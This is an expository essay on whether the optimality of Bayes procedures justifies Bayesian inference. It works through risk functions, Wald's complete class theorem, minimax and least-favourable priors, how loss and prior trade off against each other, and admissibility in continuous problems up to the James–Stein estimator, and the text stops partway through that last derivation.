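# Do Bayes-optimal procedures justify Bayesian inference? The role of the loss criterion and the chosen prior

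## How a statistical procedure is judged: loss, risk and averaging over a prior

Statistical inference means learning about an unknown quantity from data that depend partly on that quantity and partly on chance. Statisticians have long been divided into two schools over how to do this. Frequentists judge a method by its error rate over many uses. For example, a good 95% interval contains the true value in 95 uses out of 100. Bayesians start with a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, called the prior, update it with the data using Bayes's theorem, and draw their conclusions from the updated distribution, called the posterior.

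Statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950, gave frequentists and Bayesians a common way to score methods. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, the methods that pass a basic frequentist test are all Bayesian methods or limits of them. Some statisticians have taken this as a reason for frequentists to become Bayesians. Savage (1972) wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* that careful study of the frequentist test leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he did not claim that this step was mathematically conclusive. But Bayarri and Berger (2004) report in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis* that even frequentists who care about optimality tend to see the link as a mathematical coincidence, useful for ruling out poor methods but not for choosing among good ones.

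### Loss and risk

A problem in Wald's form has an unknown parameter θ, which fixes the probability distribution of the data X. A procedure δ is a rule that assigns an action to every possible data set. The action can be a single number estimating θ, a set of values, or a choice between hypotheses. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that these three types of inference differ, within the theory, only in the available actions. A loss function L(θ, a) measures numerically how bad action a is when the true value is θ.

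To illustrate all the definitions, suppose that X is a single measurement from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The task is to estimate θ, and the loss for an estimate a is the squared error, (a − θ)². One obvious procedure is to report X itself. Another is to report X/2, which moves every measurement halfway towards zero.

The loss on any one occasion depends on luck, so decision theory averages it over the data that a given θ could produce. The result is the risk function, R(θ, δ), which is a whole curve: one expected loss for each possible θ. Under squared error the risk is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. For estimates of the form α + βX, Kasy (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, derives

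R(θ, α + βX) = β² + (α + (β − 1)θ)².

The procedure X (α = 0, β = 1) has risk 1 for every θ. The procedure X/2 (α = 0, β = 1/2) has risk 1/4 + θ²/4. A third procedure, which always reports 0, has risk θ².

| True value θ | 0 | 1 | √3 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of X/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Risk of always reporting 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 25 |

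The risk curves for X and X/2 cross at |θ| = √3 (about 1.73). X/2 has the lower risk when |θ| is below this value, but above it the risk of X/2 is higher and grows without limit. Since θ is unknown, we cannot choose between the two from their risk functions alone.

Risk functions can rule out some procedures. One procedure dominates another if its risk is at least as low at every θ and lower at some θ. For example, X dominates X + 1 because X has risk 1 everywhere and X + 1 has risk 2. A procedure that no other procedure dominates is admissible. Admissibility is the basic frequentist test mentioned above, and it is hard to object to, but dominance gives only a partial ordering, which leaves X and X/2 unranked.

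Kasy describes two ways to get a complete ranking. One is to compare each procedure's highest risk over all θ. A procedure is minimax if no other procedure has a lower highest risk. The highest risk of X is 1 and that of X/2 is infinite, so a statistician who looks only at worst cases prefers X. The other way is to take a weighted average of the risk across θ, with the prior supplying the weights.

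### Averaging over a prior

Let π(θ) be a prior distribution on θ. The Bayes risk of a procedure is its risk function averaged over π, and a Bayes procedure for π minimizes this average. (Some texts, such as Shaw's *Statistical Inference* (2019), use "Bayes risk" only for the minimum value.) In the example, take the prior to be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of θ² is then 1, so X/2 has a Bayes risk of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, while X has a Bayes risk of 1. Always reporting 0 also has a Bayes risk of 1, so under this prior, reporting the measurement unchanged does no better on average than ignoring it.

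Nothing so far shows that X/2 is the best of all procedures under this prior. To prove it by comparing every conceivable function of the data looks hopeless. The way round is to change the order in which the averaging happens. Write f(x | θ) for the probability density of the data and m(x) for the density of the data averaged over the prior. Bayes's theorem makes f(x | θ)π(θ) equal to π(θ | x)m(x), where π(θ | x) is the posterior. So

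Bayes risk = ∫ [ ∫ L(θ, δ(x)) f(x | θ) dx ] π(θ) dθ
= ∫ [ ∫ L(θ, δ(x)) π(θ | x) dθ ] m(x) dx.

The inner integral on the first line is the risk function. The inner integral on the second is the posterior expected loss, which is the average loss of the action δ(x) over the posterior, with the data fixed at the observed x. We can swap the integrals if the loss is never negative. Because m(x) is never negative either, a procedure that minimizes the posterior expected loss for each x also minimizes the whole integral. Rougier calls the result "astounding", since it replaces a search over all functions of the data with a search over actions, one data set at a time.

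In the example, the posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, as Hult's *Lecture Notes* also gives. The posterior expected loss of an estimate a is therefore 1/2 + (a − x/2)², which is smallest at a = x/2. After a measurement of 3, reporting 1.5 has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 2.75 for reporting 3. X/2 is therefore the Bayes procedure, and no procedure of any form has a Bayes risk below 1/2. X/2 is also admissible, because the prior gives weight to every interval of the line, so a procedure that dominated X/2 would have a Bayes risk below this minimum.

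The average loss does not always have a minimum. Hult keeps the same model and prior but sets the loss to 1 if the estimate falls below θ and 0 otherwise. Raising the estimate then always lowers the average loss, so no finite estimate is best.

Averaging over priors also gives a proof that X is minimax. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance τ², the lowest attainable Bayes risk is τ²/(1 + τ²). The worst-case risk of any procedure is at least as large as its average risk, so it is at least τ²/(1 + τ²) for every τ. This bound approaches 1 as τ grows, so no procedure can have a worst-case risk below 1. X is therefore minimax, because its worst-case risk is exactly 1. The proof uses priors even though minimaxity is a frequentist property defined without one. Bayarri and Berger describe this as the usual way to obtain minimax results.

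### Confidence sets and credible sets

A statistician often wants a range of values rather than a single estimate. The coverage of a set-valued procedure at θ is the probability, over data generated at that θ, that the set contains θ. A 95% confidence set is a procedure whose coverage is at least 95% at every θ. In the example, the interval X ± 1.96 has coverage of exactly 95% at every θ. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, stress that coverage is a property of the technique, not of the particular limits that one experiment yields.

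A 95% credible set, by contrast, contains 95% of the posterior probability given the observed data. Many sets meet that condition. A common choice is the set whose points all have higher posterior density than any point outside it, as defined in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026). In the example, that set is X/2 ± 1.386, which is about 2.77 units long, compared with 3.92 for the confidence interval.

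The shorter interval's coverage falls below 95% once |θ| exceeds roughly 1.13. The interval contains θ when the measurement error lies within 2.77 of θ itself, which gives a coverage of 99.4% at θ = 0, 96.2% at θ = 1, 78% at θ = 2 and only 41% at θ = 3. When θ is drawn from the prior each time, however, the interval contains θ in exactly 95% of cases.

This balance does not depend on the normal distribution. If the loss is 1 when a set misses θ and 0 when it contains θ, the posterior expected loss of a 95% credible set is 5% for every data set. Exchanging the integrals as before shows that its Bayes risk is also 5%, so its coverage averaged over the prior is 95%. Heinrich and colleagues prove this for counting experiments in particle physics. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, prove it more generally and illustrate it with 80% intervals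 in the same normal model. In their example, coverage is above 80% where the prior density is high, below 80% where it is low, and 80% on average.

Bayarri and Berger argue that a guarantee that holds on average over θ is close to what users of statistics need. In practice, they say, a statistician applies the same method to a long series of different problems, each with its own θ, rather than repeating one experiment at a fixed θ, so the success rate over all these problems is what matters. They cite an interval for a success probability, based on 50 trials, whose coverage falls to 88.4% at certain values of that probability but stays close to 95% when averaged over neighbouring values. Heinrich and colleagues are more doubtful, and regard average coverage in their own problem as of academic interest. Their prior is flat over all possible signal rates, so very large rates dominate the average,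 while physicists mostly care about small ones.

The disagreement is partly about what to treat as random. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) attributes the different notions of coverage to this choice. The disagreement is also about whether the prior resembles the distribution of true values across the series of problems. If the statistician uses the prior with variance 1 but the true values have a standard deviation of 3, the "95%" credible interval contains the true value about 62% of the time, and X/2 has an average squared error of 2.5, compared with 1 for X.

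### The argument under examination

With these definitions the case for moving from Wald's mathematics to Bayesian inference can be set out in four steps.

1. A procedure should do well by its risk function, that is, by its expected loss at each θ.
2. Bayes procedures are optimal in that respect. Each has the lowest risk averaged over its own prior and, by Wald's theorem, the admissible procedures are (under conditions) Bayes procedures or limits of them.
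3. A statistician who cares about risk should therefore use a Bayes procedure.
4. That statistician should therefore reason as a Bayesian: adopt a prior, update it on the data, and treat the posterior as the right state of belief about θ.

A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)*, suggests that a version of this argument might persuade a frequentist to prefer posterior distributions to confidence intervals. The argument is open to question in three places.

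Step 1 leaves the criterion open. A procedure is optimal only relative to a loss, and changing the loss can change the answer. If underestimating θ costs three times as much per unit as overestimating it, the Bayes estimate in the example changes from X/2 to about X/2 + 0.48. Choosing a loss is harder for sets. Rougier considers a loss equal to the size of the set plus a penalty κ if the set misses θ. In the normal example, the 95% credible interval is optimal when κ is about 12.1, and the empty set is optimal when κ is below about 1.77. Rougier concedes that no one has this loss function and that κ is very hard to specify. Even penalising an interval's length rather than its squared length can matter.

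Step 3 does not identify which Bayes procedure to use, so a good prior has to come from somewhere else. The prior in the example could have been normal with mean 10 and variance 1, and the Bayes estimate would then have been (X + 10)/2. Like X/2, that estimate is admissible and minimises the Bayes risk under its own prior, but its risk at θ = 0 is 25.25, compared with 2 for the inadmissible estimate X + 1. Rougier points out that an admissible procedure need not dominate a given inadmissible one, so knowing that one's method is inadmissible is no reason to switch to an arbitrary Bayes procedure.

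Step 4 goes from using a procedure to holding beliefs. In the Bayes risk the prior acts as a set of weights, which Kasy compares to the weights an economist might give to different people's welfare. These weights need not be beliefs. A statistician might choose X/2 because accuracy near zero matters most, without thinking that θ is probably near zero. We cannot infer the motive from the choice of procedure, because doubling the loss at some values of θ affects that choice in the same way as doubling their prior weight.

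Long-run performance can be a poor guide to the case at hand. Bayarri and Berger give an example with two observations, each equal to θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. A procedure that reports the midpoint when the observations differ, and the first observation minus 1 when they agree, is right 75% of the time. But it is always right when the observations differ and right only half the time when they agree. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior gives those two figures automatically. A frequentist can also obtain them by calculating coverage separately for the two kinds of data, so the example supports attending to the data in hand more clearly than it supports Bayesian belief.

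According to Lee (2026), Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals, would not assign a calculated interval a probability strictly between 0 and 1 of covering the true value. Lee argues that frequentists can say more, because under scoring rules that reward honest probabilities the nominal level is still the best constant forecast of coverage after the data are in. In the two-observation example, the best constant forecast is 75%, but a forecaster can do better by saying 100% or 50% depending on the data.

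## Wald's proof that undominated procedures are Bayes procedures, 1939 to 1950

Wald came to statistics from geometry. He worked in Vienna until the Nazi takeover of Austria in 1938, then moved to the United States and joined Columbia University. According to Schneeweiss's *Abraham Wald* (2005), an article Wald published in 1939 contains all the main concepts of decision theory, though not always under their present names.

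Statisticians then had one theory for testing a hypothesis and another for estimating a quantity. Wald wanted a single theory that covered both, along with problems that fit neither. In *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, Wald (1942) gives the example of a manufacturer who must keep a product's quality between two limits and uses a sample to decide whether it is too low, acceptable or too high. Wald thought the choice of a rule should depend on how much each kind of mistake matters, so he did not consider it best to estimate the quality and see where the estimate falls.

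Wald therefore asked the user to start with a loss function, which he called a weight function. Because the choice of loss depends on the purpose of the investigation, he did not consider it a mathematical or statistical question. In industrial production, the loss could often be a sum of money. Once the user had fixed the loss, Wald's first principle was to choose an admissible procedure, which he thought hardly anyone could object to. Many procedures are usually admissible, so he needed a second principle.

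One option was to average the risk over a prior. Wald called this very reasonable for people who can express their prior confidence in numbers, but he doubted that anyone could do so meaningfully. He preferred the minimax procedure, partly because its risk was the same at every parameter value in the cases he had studied. The user then knows the exact risk without knowing θ, just as someone using a 95% confidence interval knows it has a 5% chance of missing θ.

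Wald used priors as a tool. Spanos (2012), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, quotes the 1939 passage in which Wald explained why. Wald repeated Neyman's objection that θ is an unknown constant and so has no probability distribution. He added that even if θ did vary, we would generally have no way of finding its distribution. He nevertheless used a hypothetical distribution because "it proves to be useful in deducing certain theorems" and in calculating the best procedures.

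The complete class theorem is the most important result here. Wald published a version in 1947 and gave the general theory in his 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*. In the simplest case, where θ has finitely many possible values, the theorem implies that every admissible procedure is a Bayes procedure for some prior.

### The proof in a picture

Suppose that a buyer receives a large batch of parts. The batch is either good, with 20% of the parts defective, or bad, with 60% defective. The buyer tests one part and then accepts or rejects the batch. Rejecting a good batch costs 10, accepting a bad batch also costs 10, and a correct decision costs nothing. This gives four procedures:

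| Procedure | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 10 |
| Trust the test (accept only if the part works) | 2 | 4 |
| Always reject | 10 | 0 |
| Reverse the test (accept only if the part is defective) | 8 | 6 |

We can plot each procedure as a point, with the risk for a good batch on the horizontal axis and the risk for a bad batch on the vertical axis. The buyer can also choose between procedures at random. Tossing a fair coin to decide between always accepting and trusting the test gives risks of 1 and 7, the point halfway between (0, 10) and (2, 4). By changing the odds and mixing all four procedures, the buyer can reach every point of the quadrilateral whose corners are the four procedures. This region is the risk set.

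One point dominates another if it is further left and no higher, or lower and no further right. The undominated points are therefore those on the quadrilateral's lower-left edge, which runs from (0, 10) to (2, 4) and then to (10, 0).

If a prior assigns probability π to a good batch, a procedure's Bayes risk is π times its horizontal coordinate plus 1 − π times its vertical coordinate. Procedures with the same Bayes risk therefore lie on a straight line with slope −π/(1 − π). To find the Bayes procedure, we slide this line down and to the left as far as it can go while touching the quadrilateral. If π is 1/2, the last point it touches is (2, 4), where the Bayes risk is 3.

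Wald's theorem goes in the opposite direction. We start with an undominated point and look for a line that touches the risk set there without cutting through it. At (1, 7), the only such line runs along the edge and has slope −3, so π must be 3/4. At the corner (2, 4), any slope from −3 to −1/2 works, so trusting the test is the Bayes procedure for every π from 1/3 to 3/4.

The argument depends on allowing randomised procedures. Suppose the buyer could only always accept, always reject, or use a compromise procedure with risks of 6 and 6. Neither of the other two procedures dominates the compromise, but it is not a Bayes procedure, because its Bayes risk is 6 under every prior, while the better of the other two never has a Bayes risk above 5. The compromise is no longer an exception once the buyer can toss a fair coin to choose between accepting and rejecting, because the coin toss has risks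 of 5 and 5 and so dominates it.

Statisticians rarely choose an estimate at random, and for many loss functions they do not need to. Hodges and Lehmann (1950) showed in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* that unrandomised estimates are enough whenever the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is. Reporting the average of two estimates then does at least as well as tossing a coin to choose between them.

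### The proof for any finite number of values

The same reasoning works for k parameter values, θ₁ to θₖ. Rougier gives a proof along these lines.

Each procedure δ corresponds to a point in k-dimensional space with coordinates R(θ₁, δ), …, R(θₖ, δ). If we choose among procedures at random, the resulting risk point is the average of their risk points, weighted by the probabilities of choosing them. The risk set S therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex.

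Let r be the risk point of an admissible procedure δ. Let Q be the set of all points that have every coordinate smaller than the corresponding coordinate of r. Q is also convex, and it has no point in common with S, because a procedure with its risk point in Q would dominate δ. By a standard theorem of geometry, a flat surface separates any two convex sets that do not overlap. The surface is a line when k = 2, a plane when k = 3 and a hyperplane in general. In symbols, there are numbers a₁, …, aₖ, not all zero, and a number c such that

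a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ ≤ c for every x in Q,
a₁s₁ + … + aₖsₖ ≥ c for every s in S.

None of the a's can be negative. Q extends to minus infinity along every axis, so if a₁, say, were negative, we could push the sum for Q above c by making x₁ negative enough. Dividing each a by their total then gives k non-negative weights that add up to 1, and these weights are the prior.

The last step is to show that δ is a Bayes procedure for this prior. Points of Q come as close to r as we like, so a₁r₁ + … + aₖrₖ is at most c. But r is also in S, so the sum is at least c. It therefore equals c, and no point of S has a smaller sum. Dividing the sum by the total of the a's gives the Bayes risk, so no procedure has a lower Bayes risk than δ.

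The proof derives the prior from the shape of the risk set, as the direction perpendicular to a hyperplane that touches the set. It makes no use of anyone's opinion about θ.

A class of procedures is complete, the property that gives the theorem its name, if every procedure outside it is dominated by one inside it. In the finite case, the admissible procedures form a complete class. To see this, take any dominated procedure, consider all those with risk no higher at any θ, and pick one with the lowest total risk. Nothing can dominate the one picked, because any procedure that did would have a lower total. In the example, starting with the procedure that reverses the test leads to the one that trusts it. A statistician who considers only Bayes procedures therefore loses nothing by the standard of dominance. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision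 Functions*, examined the smallest such class for finite problems. With infinitely many parameter values, the equivalence needs strong assumptions, and *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that without them some admissible procedures are not Bayes.

### When a Bayes procedure is admissible

The converse needs a condition, because a Bayes procedure can be dominated. Suppose that 10% of the parts in a bad batch are cracked and that good batches never contain cracked parts. A buyer who is certain that the batch is good gives the bad batch a weight of zero, so the risk for a bad batch doesn't affect the Bayes risk. Always accepting and accepting unless the tested part is cracked both have a Bayes risk of 0, so both are Bayes procedures for this prior. But the second procedure dominates the first, because both have a risk of 0 for a good batch, while for a bad batch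 the second has a risk of 9 and the first has a risk of 10.

A Bayes procedure cannot be dominated if the prior gives every parameter value positive weight, which is also what made X/2 admissible in the normal example. Nor can it be dominated if it is the only Bayes procedure for that prior, because a dominating procedure would have a Bayes risk at least as low and so would also be Bayes. When θ is continuous, Shaw requires a finite Bayes risk and continuous risk functions in addition to the positive prior.

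Rougier combines both directions by stating that a procedure is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes procedure for a prior with strictly positive weights. This holds if the sets of actions and possible data are finite too, since the risk set then has flat sides and a finite number of corners. With infinitely many actions, the edge can be curved. Suppose the risk set is a disc with centre (5, 5) and radius 5. Its leftmost point, (0, 5), is admissible, but the tangent there is vertical, which corresponds to a prior with zero weight on the bad batch. So in general we can guarantee only that the weights are non-negative.

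### Choosing the prior to suit the loss

The minimax procedure, which Wald favoured, shows that a prior can arise without representing anyone's belief. In the batch example, the lowest possible worst-case risk is 10/3. The buyer achieves it by following the test result with probability 5/6 and, with probability 1/6, rejecting the batch whatever the result. This procedure is admissible, so by the theorem it is Bayes for some prior, in this case a probability of 1/3 that the batch is good.

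Schneeweiss describes Wald's theory as a game between the statistician and Nature, in which a prior is a randomised strategy for Nature. In this example, Nature's best strategy is a prior of 1/3, because it maximises the buyer's lowest achievable average loss. Statisticians call such a prior least favourable. It depends on the costs and the accuracy of the test, not on what the buyer knows about the supplier. If accepting a bad batch cost 20 instead of 10, the least favourable prior would be 1/2.

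The standard example comes from Hodges and Lehmann's work on estimating a probability. Let X be the number of successes in n independent trials, each with an unknown probability p of success. The natural estimate is X/n, which has a risk of p(1 − p)/n under squared error. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, derives the minimax estimate by starting with a Beta(a, b) prior, which has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The Bayes estimate is (X + a)/(n + a + b), and its risk is

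[np(1 − p) + (a − (a + b)p)²] / (n + a + b)².

We can choose a and b to make this risk the same for every p. The terms in p² cancel if (a + b)² = n, and those in p cancel if 2a(a + b) = n. The solution is a = b = √n/2, which gives the estimate

(X + √n/2)/(n + √n),

with a constant risk of 1/[4(√n + 1)²]. A Bayes procedure with constant risk is always minimax, because its worst-case risk equals the lowest attainable Bayes risk, the same lower bound that showed X to be minimax in the normal example.

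For n = 16, the prior is Beta(2, 2), the estimate is (X + 2)/20, and the risk is 0.01 for every p. The risk of X/16 is higher when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, reaching about 0.0156 at p = 1/2, and lower outside that range.

The case for the minimax estimate weakens as n grows. With 10,000 trials, its risk is lower than that of X/n only when p is between about 0.43 and 0.57, and even at p = 1/2 it is only about 2% lower. At p = 0.1, its risk is 2.7 times that of X/n. For 10,000 trials, its prior is Beta(50, 50), which puts most of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. If these priors represented beliefs, planning a longer experiment would make a statistician more confident that p is close to 1/2.

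The loss function can also be changed. Squared error treats an error of 0.05 as equally serious at p = 0.5 and at p = 0.01. In a second paper, *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality* (1951), Hodges and Lehmann write that squared error is the classical choice mainly because it is convenient. They suggest dividing it by the variance of the data, to measure an error against the difficulty of the problem. In the binomial case this amounts to the loss (estimate − p)²/[p(1 − p)]. Under this loss, the risk of X/n is 1/n for every p, and X/n is the minimax estimate. It is also the Bayes estimate for a uniform prior at every sample size.

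For 16 trials, the risks under the two losses are as follows:

| True value p | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error: risk of X/16 | 0.0030 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0156 |
| Squared error: risk of (X + 2)/20 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Squared error divided by p(1 − p): risk of X/16 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Squared error divided by p(1 − p): risk of (X + 2)/20 | 0.2105 | 0.1111 | 0.0625 | 0.0400 |

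At each value of p, the change of loss divides both risks by the same number, so the same estimate still has the lower risk. The change therefore cannot create or remove dominance, and Hodges and Lehmann use this fact to carry proofs of admissibility from one loss to the other. Both estimates are admissible under both losses, but the change of loss affects which of them is minimax and which prior goes with each.

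### Only the product of loss and prior matters

The general reason is simple. The prior and the loss enter the Bayes risk only through their product, L(θ, a)π(θ). For any positive function w(θ),

L · π = (L · w) · (π/w).

If we multiply the loss by w and divide the prior by w, the Bayes risk of every procedure stays the same, and so does the Bayes procedure. We can rescale π/w to add up to 1 if its total is finite. When θ has finitely many values, we can turn any prior with positive weights into any other by choosing a suitable w. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a user's prior from their procedure alone.

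Take the estimate (X + 2)/20 again, and suppose that 16 trials produce no successes, so that the estimate is 0.1. At least three combinations of loss and prior lead to this estimate, and they disagree about how likely it is that p is below 5%:

| Loss | Prior | Estimate of p after 0 successes in 16 | Posterior probability that p is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error times p(1 − p) | Uniform | 0.1 | 58% |
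| Squared error | Beta(2, 2) | 0.1 | 25% |
| Squared error divided by p(1 − p) | Beta(3, 3) | 0.1 | 8% |

Three statisticians with these losses and priors would report the same estimate for every possible data set, even though one thinks that p is probably below 5% and another thinks this very unlikely. Their disagreement is harmless if they only need to choose an estimate, but it matters a lot if they want to report a posterior distribution, as is usual in Bayesian inference.

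Wald's theorem takes the loss as given. In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin showed that a weak set of rationality axioms is not enough to recover both the loss and the prior, even from a richer record of someone's choices. Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, reports that Rubin kept the axioms as weak as possible because he was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour.

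Rubin started with the choices that a person makes from any list of actions, including random mixtures of them. The axioms require that the person can choose from any list of up to three actions, and that removing actions that the person would not have chosen leaves the choice unchanged. They also require that when chance decides which of several problems the person will face, the person plans for each problem independently of the others. With two technical axioms, about infinite lists and continuity, these imply that for each state of the world i the person acts as if maximising a numerical utility Uᵢ. (Utility is loss with the sign reversed.) A further axiom, equivalent to what Savage called the sure-thing principle, covers choices made without knowing the state. In such cases the person maximises a weighted sum,

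U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ.

This has the same form as minimising a Bayes risk, so Rubin's search for an alternative ended in Bayesian behaviour. But the weights need not be probabilities. Choices within state i determine Uᵢ only up to its zero point and scale, so we can double Uᵢ and halve wᵢ. If the person does have a probability πᵢ for state i, then wᵢ = πᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is an unknown scale factor, and the choices determine only the product. Rubin compared the problem to that of a group decision. We have no common unit for adding up utilities across states, just as we have none for adding them up across people.

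Some critics object that Rubin's axioms presuppose a randomising device, and hence probabilities. Wald's proof assumes such a device too. The objection concerns the axioms' starting point and does not help separate utility from prior. Rubin thought people could behave as Bayesians without separating the two, and for decisions that seems right. A buyer deciding whether to accept a batch needs only the product of utility and prior probability, but someone who asks the buyer how likely the batch is to be good needs the probability itself.

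### Fixing the loss in advance

Someone who claims that admissible procedures reveal beliefs can reply that Wald told statisticians to settle the loss first. Once we know the loss, we can no longer move a factor w between it and the prior. In the batch example, if both mistakes really cost 10, a buyer who trusts the test must give a good batch a weight between 1/3 and 3/4. Observing more decisions can narrow this range. If the cost of accepting a bad batch rises while the other cost stays at 10, and the buyer, after testing a part that works, keeps accepting until the rising cost reaches 30, the weight must be 0.6.

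This is a good reply when the loss is known, as it may well be in industrial inspection, but it depends on a unit of loss having the same importance in every state. If the batch is bad, the buyer may also face claims from customers, so that each further unit of money lost matters twice as much. The same behaviour would then imply a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.6. Rubin's result allows for additional axioms that would settle how losses in different states compare, but the choices his own axioms cover cannot settle it. The reply is even weaker in scientific estimation, because a statistician who adopts squared error for convenience has not measured the loss from a mistake at any value of p.

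Even when the loss is known, a Bayes procedure may not identify a single prior. Hoff points out that the binomial Bayes estimate under squared error depends only on the first n + 1 moments of the prior (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ⁺¹). Two priors that share these moments give the same estimate for every data set, though their higher moments may differ.

Identifying the weights does not show that they are beliefs either. For 16 trials under squared error, a statistician who believes in the Beta(2, 2) prior and one who wants the lowest worst-case risk will both use the estimate (X + 2)/20. For 10,000 trials, the first will keep the same prior and use (X + 2)/10,004, while the second will change priors and use (X + 50)/10,100.

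## Where the equivalence breaks down: infinitely many parameter values, 1955 onwards

Wald's finite theorem covers a buyer with two kinds of batch, but most quantities that statisticians estimate can take any value in a continuous range. A risk function then has infinitely many coordinates, and the hyperplane proof no longer guarantees a prior. The weights may concentrate ever closer to a value outside the range, or move off to infinity, so that their limit is not a probability distribution on the range.

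The equivalence survives in some continuous problems. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, prove that every admissible procedure is Bayes if the parameter's range is compact (for real numbers, closed and bounded) and all risk functions are continuous. Estimating a success probability, which lies between 0 and 1 inclusive, meets both conditions. The prior can be strange, though. For X successes in 16 trials, the usual estimate X/16 is Bayes for a prior that puts half its weight on a success probability of 0 and half on 1. Under that prior, 7 successes can never occur, so any estimate for that outcome is as good as any other.

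An example from Duanmu and Roy shows that removing one endpoint is enough to break the equivalence. Suppose that a coin's chance of heads, θ, can be any number above 0 and up to 1. A statistician tosses the coin once and estimates θ under squared error. Always reporting 0 is admissible. When θ is close to 0, the toss almost always gives tails, so any estimator that matches this one must also report 0 after tails. If it then reports some b > 0 after heads, it does worse whenever θ is below b/2. But no prior on the allowed values makes 0 the Bayes estimate, because that estimate is the posterior mean, which is positive when θ must be positive. The prior would have to put all its weight on θ = 0, which is not a possible value.

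### Limits of Bayes procedures

Priors that concentrate closer and closer to 0 have Bayes estimates that approach 0, so always reporting 0 is a limit of Bayes procedures. Wald proved a general theorem of this kind in 1949, and Lucien Le Cam extended it in 1955. Duanmu and Roy quote a later version for estimation problems, which assumes that the data have a positive density at every θ, and that the loss is strictly convex in the estimate and grows without limit as the estimate moves away. Under these assumptions, every admissible procedure is the limit of a sequence of Bayes procedures, each with a prior on finitely many points, and the convergence holds for almost every data set.

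A limit of Bayes procedures can be inadmissible, so statisticians also needed a test for admissibility itself, which Charles Stein supplied in 1955. A procedure passes if, for every parameter value θ₀ and every ε > 0, there is a prior that gives θ₀ some positive weight w and under which the procedure's Bayes risk is within εw of the lowest possible. Any procedure that passes is admissible. If a rival dominated it and had a risk lower by 2ε at some θ₀, the rival's Bayes risk under the corresponding prior would be lower by at least 2εw, which is impossible when the procedure is within εw of the minimum. Stein also proved the converse, that every admissible procedure passes, but only under further conditions, which *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* sets out. The set of procedures must be compact in a certain sense, and some related games between the statistician and Nature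 must have a definite value.

### One normal mean

If X is a single measurement from a normal distribution, X is an admissible estimate of the mean, but it is not Bayes for any proper prior.

To see why it is not Bayes, let m(x) again be the density of the data averaged over the prior. Differentiating m for the normal model gives

posterior mean = x + m′(x)/m(x).

For X to be the Bayes estimate, m′(x) would have to be 0 for every x, so m would be constant. But a positive constant has an infinite integral over the whole line, so it can't be a probability density. Under the flat improper prior, m is constant, yet the posterior is still a probability distribution, normal with mean x and variance 1, and X minimises the expected loss under it. Statisticians call such a procedure generalized Bayes. In 1978, James Berger and Cidambi Srinivasan proved that every admissible estimate is generalized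 Bayes for a broad group of models, including the normal, and for suitable convex losses.

The proof that X is admissible uses a sequence of proper priors, a technique named after Colin Blyth. The minimax proof showed that, under a normal prior with variance τ², no estimator can have an average risk more than 1/(1 + τ²) below that of X. Suppose an estimator dominated X and had a risk lower by at least 0.01 for every θ between −0.5 and 0.5. For large τ, the prior gives this interval a weight of about 0.4/τ, so the estimator's average risk would be lower than that of X by at least about 0.004/τ. At τ = 1,000 that is 0.000004, but the largest possible difference is about 0.000001. The same contradiction arises for any other interval and size of improvement, because 1/τ shrinks more slowly than 1/τ².

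### Three or more means

Suppose there are p independent measurements X₁, …, X_p, each with variance 1 and its own unknown mean. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. Reporting every measurement unchanged has a risk of p, whatever the means are. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that this estimate is admissible for one or two means and inadmissible for three or more. The result became known as Stein's paradox because the quantities need not be related. Stein thanked John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to overcome his conviction that the usual estimate must be admissible.

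Stein's informal argument concerns length. Write ‖X‖² for X₁² + … + X_p². Its average value is ‖θ‖² + p, so X tends to be longer than θ. With 100 means and ‖X‖² = 200, ‖θ‖² is probably near 100, and it makes sense to shrink the estimate towards zero. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula:

estimate = (1 − (p − 2)/‖X‖²) X.

If the measurements are 3, 1 and 2, for example, then ‖X‖² = 14 and the estimates are 2.79, 0.93 and 1.86.

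To find the risk, replace p − 2 by a constant b and expand the loss:

‖X − θ‖² − 2b (X − θ)·X/‖X‖² + b²/‖X‖².

The first term averages p. At θ = 0 the product (X − θ)·X equals ‖X‖², so the second term is exactly −2b. The third term averages b²/(p − 2), because ‖X‖² then has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, and its reciprocal has mean 1/(p − 2) when p is at least 3. The risk at zero is therefore

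p − 2b + b²/(p − 2),

which is smallest at b = p − 2, where it equals 2. With 100 means, the risk at zero falls from 100 to 2.

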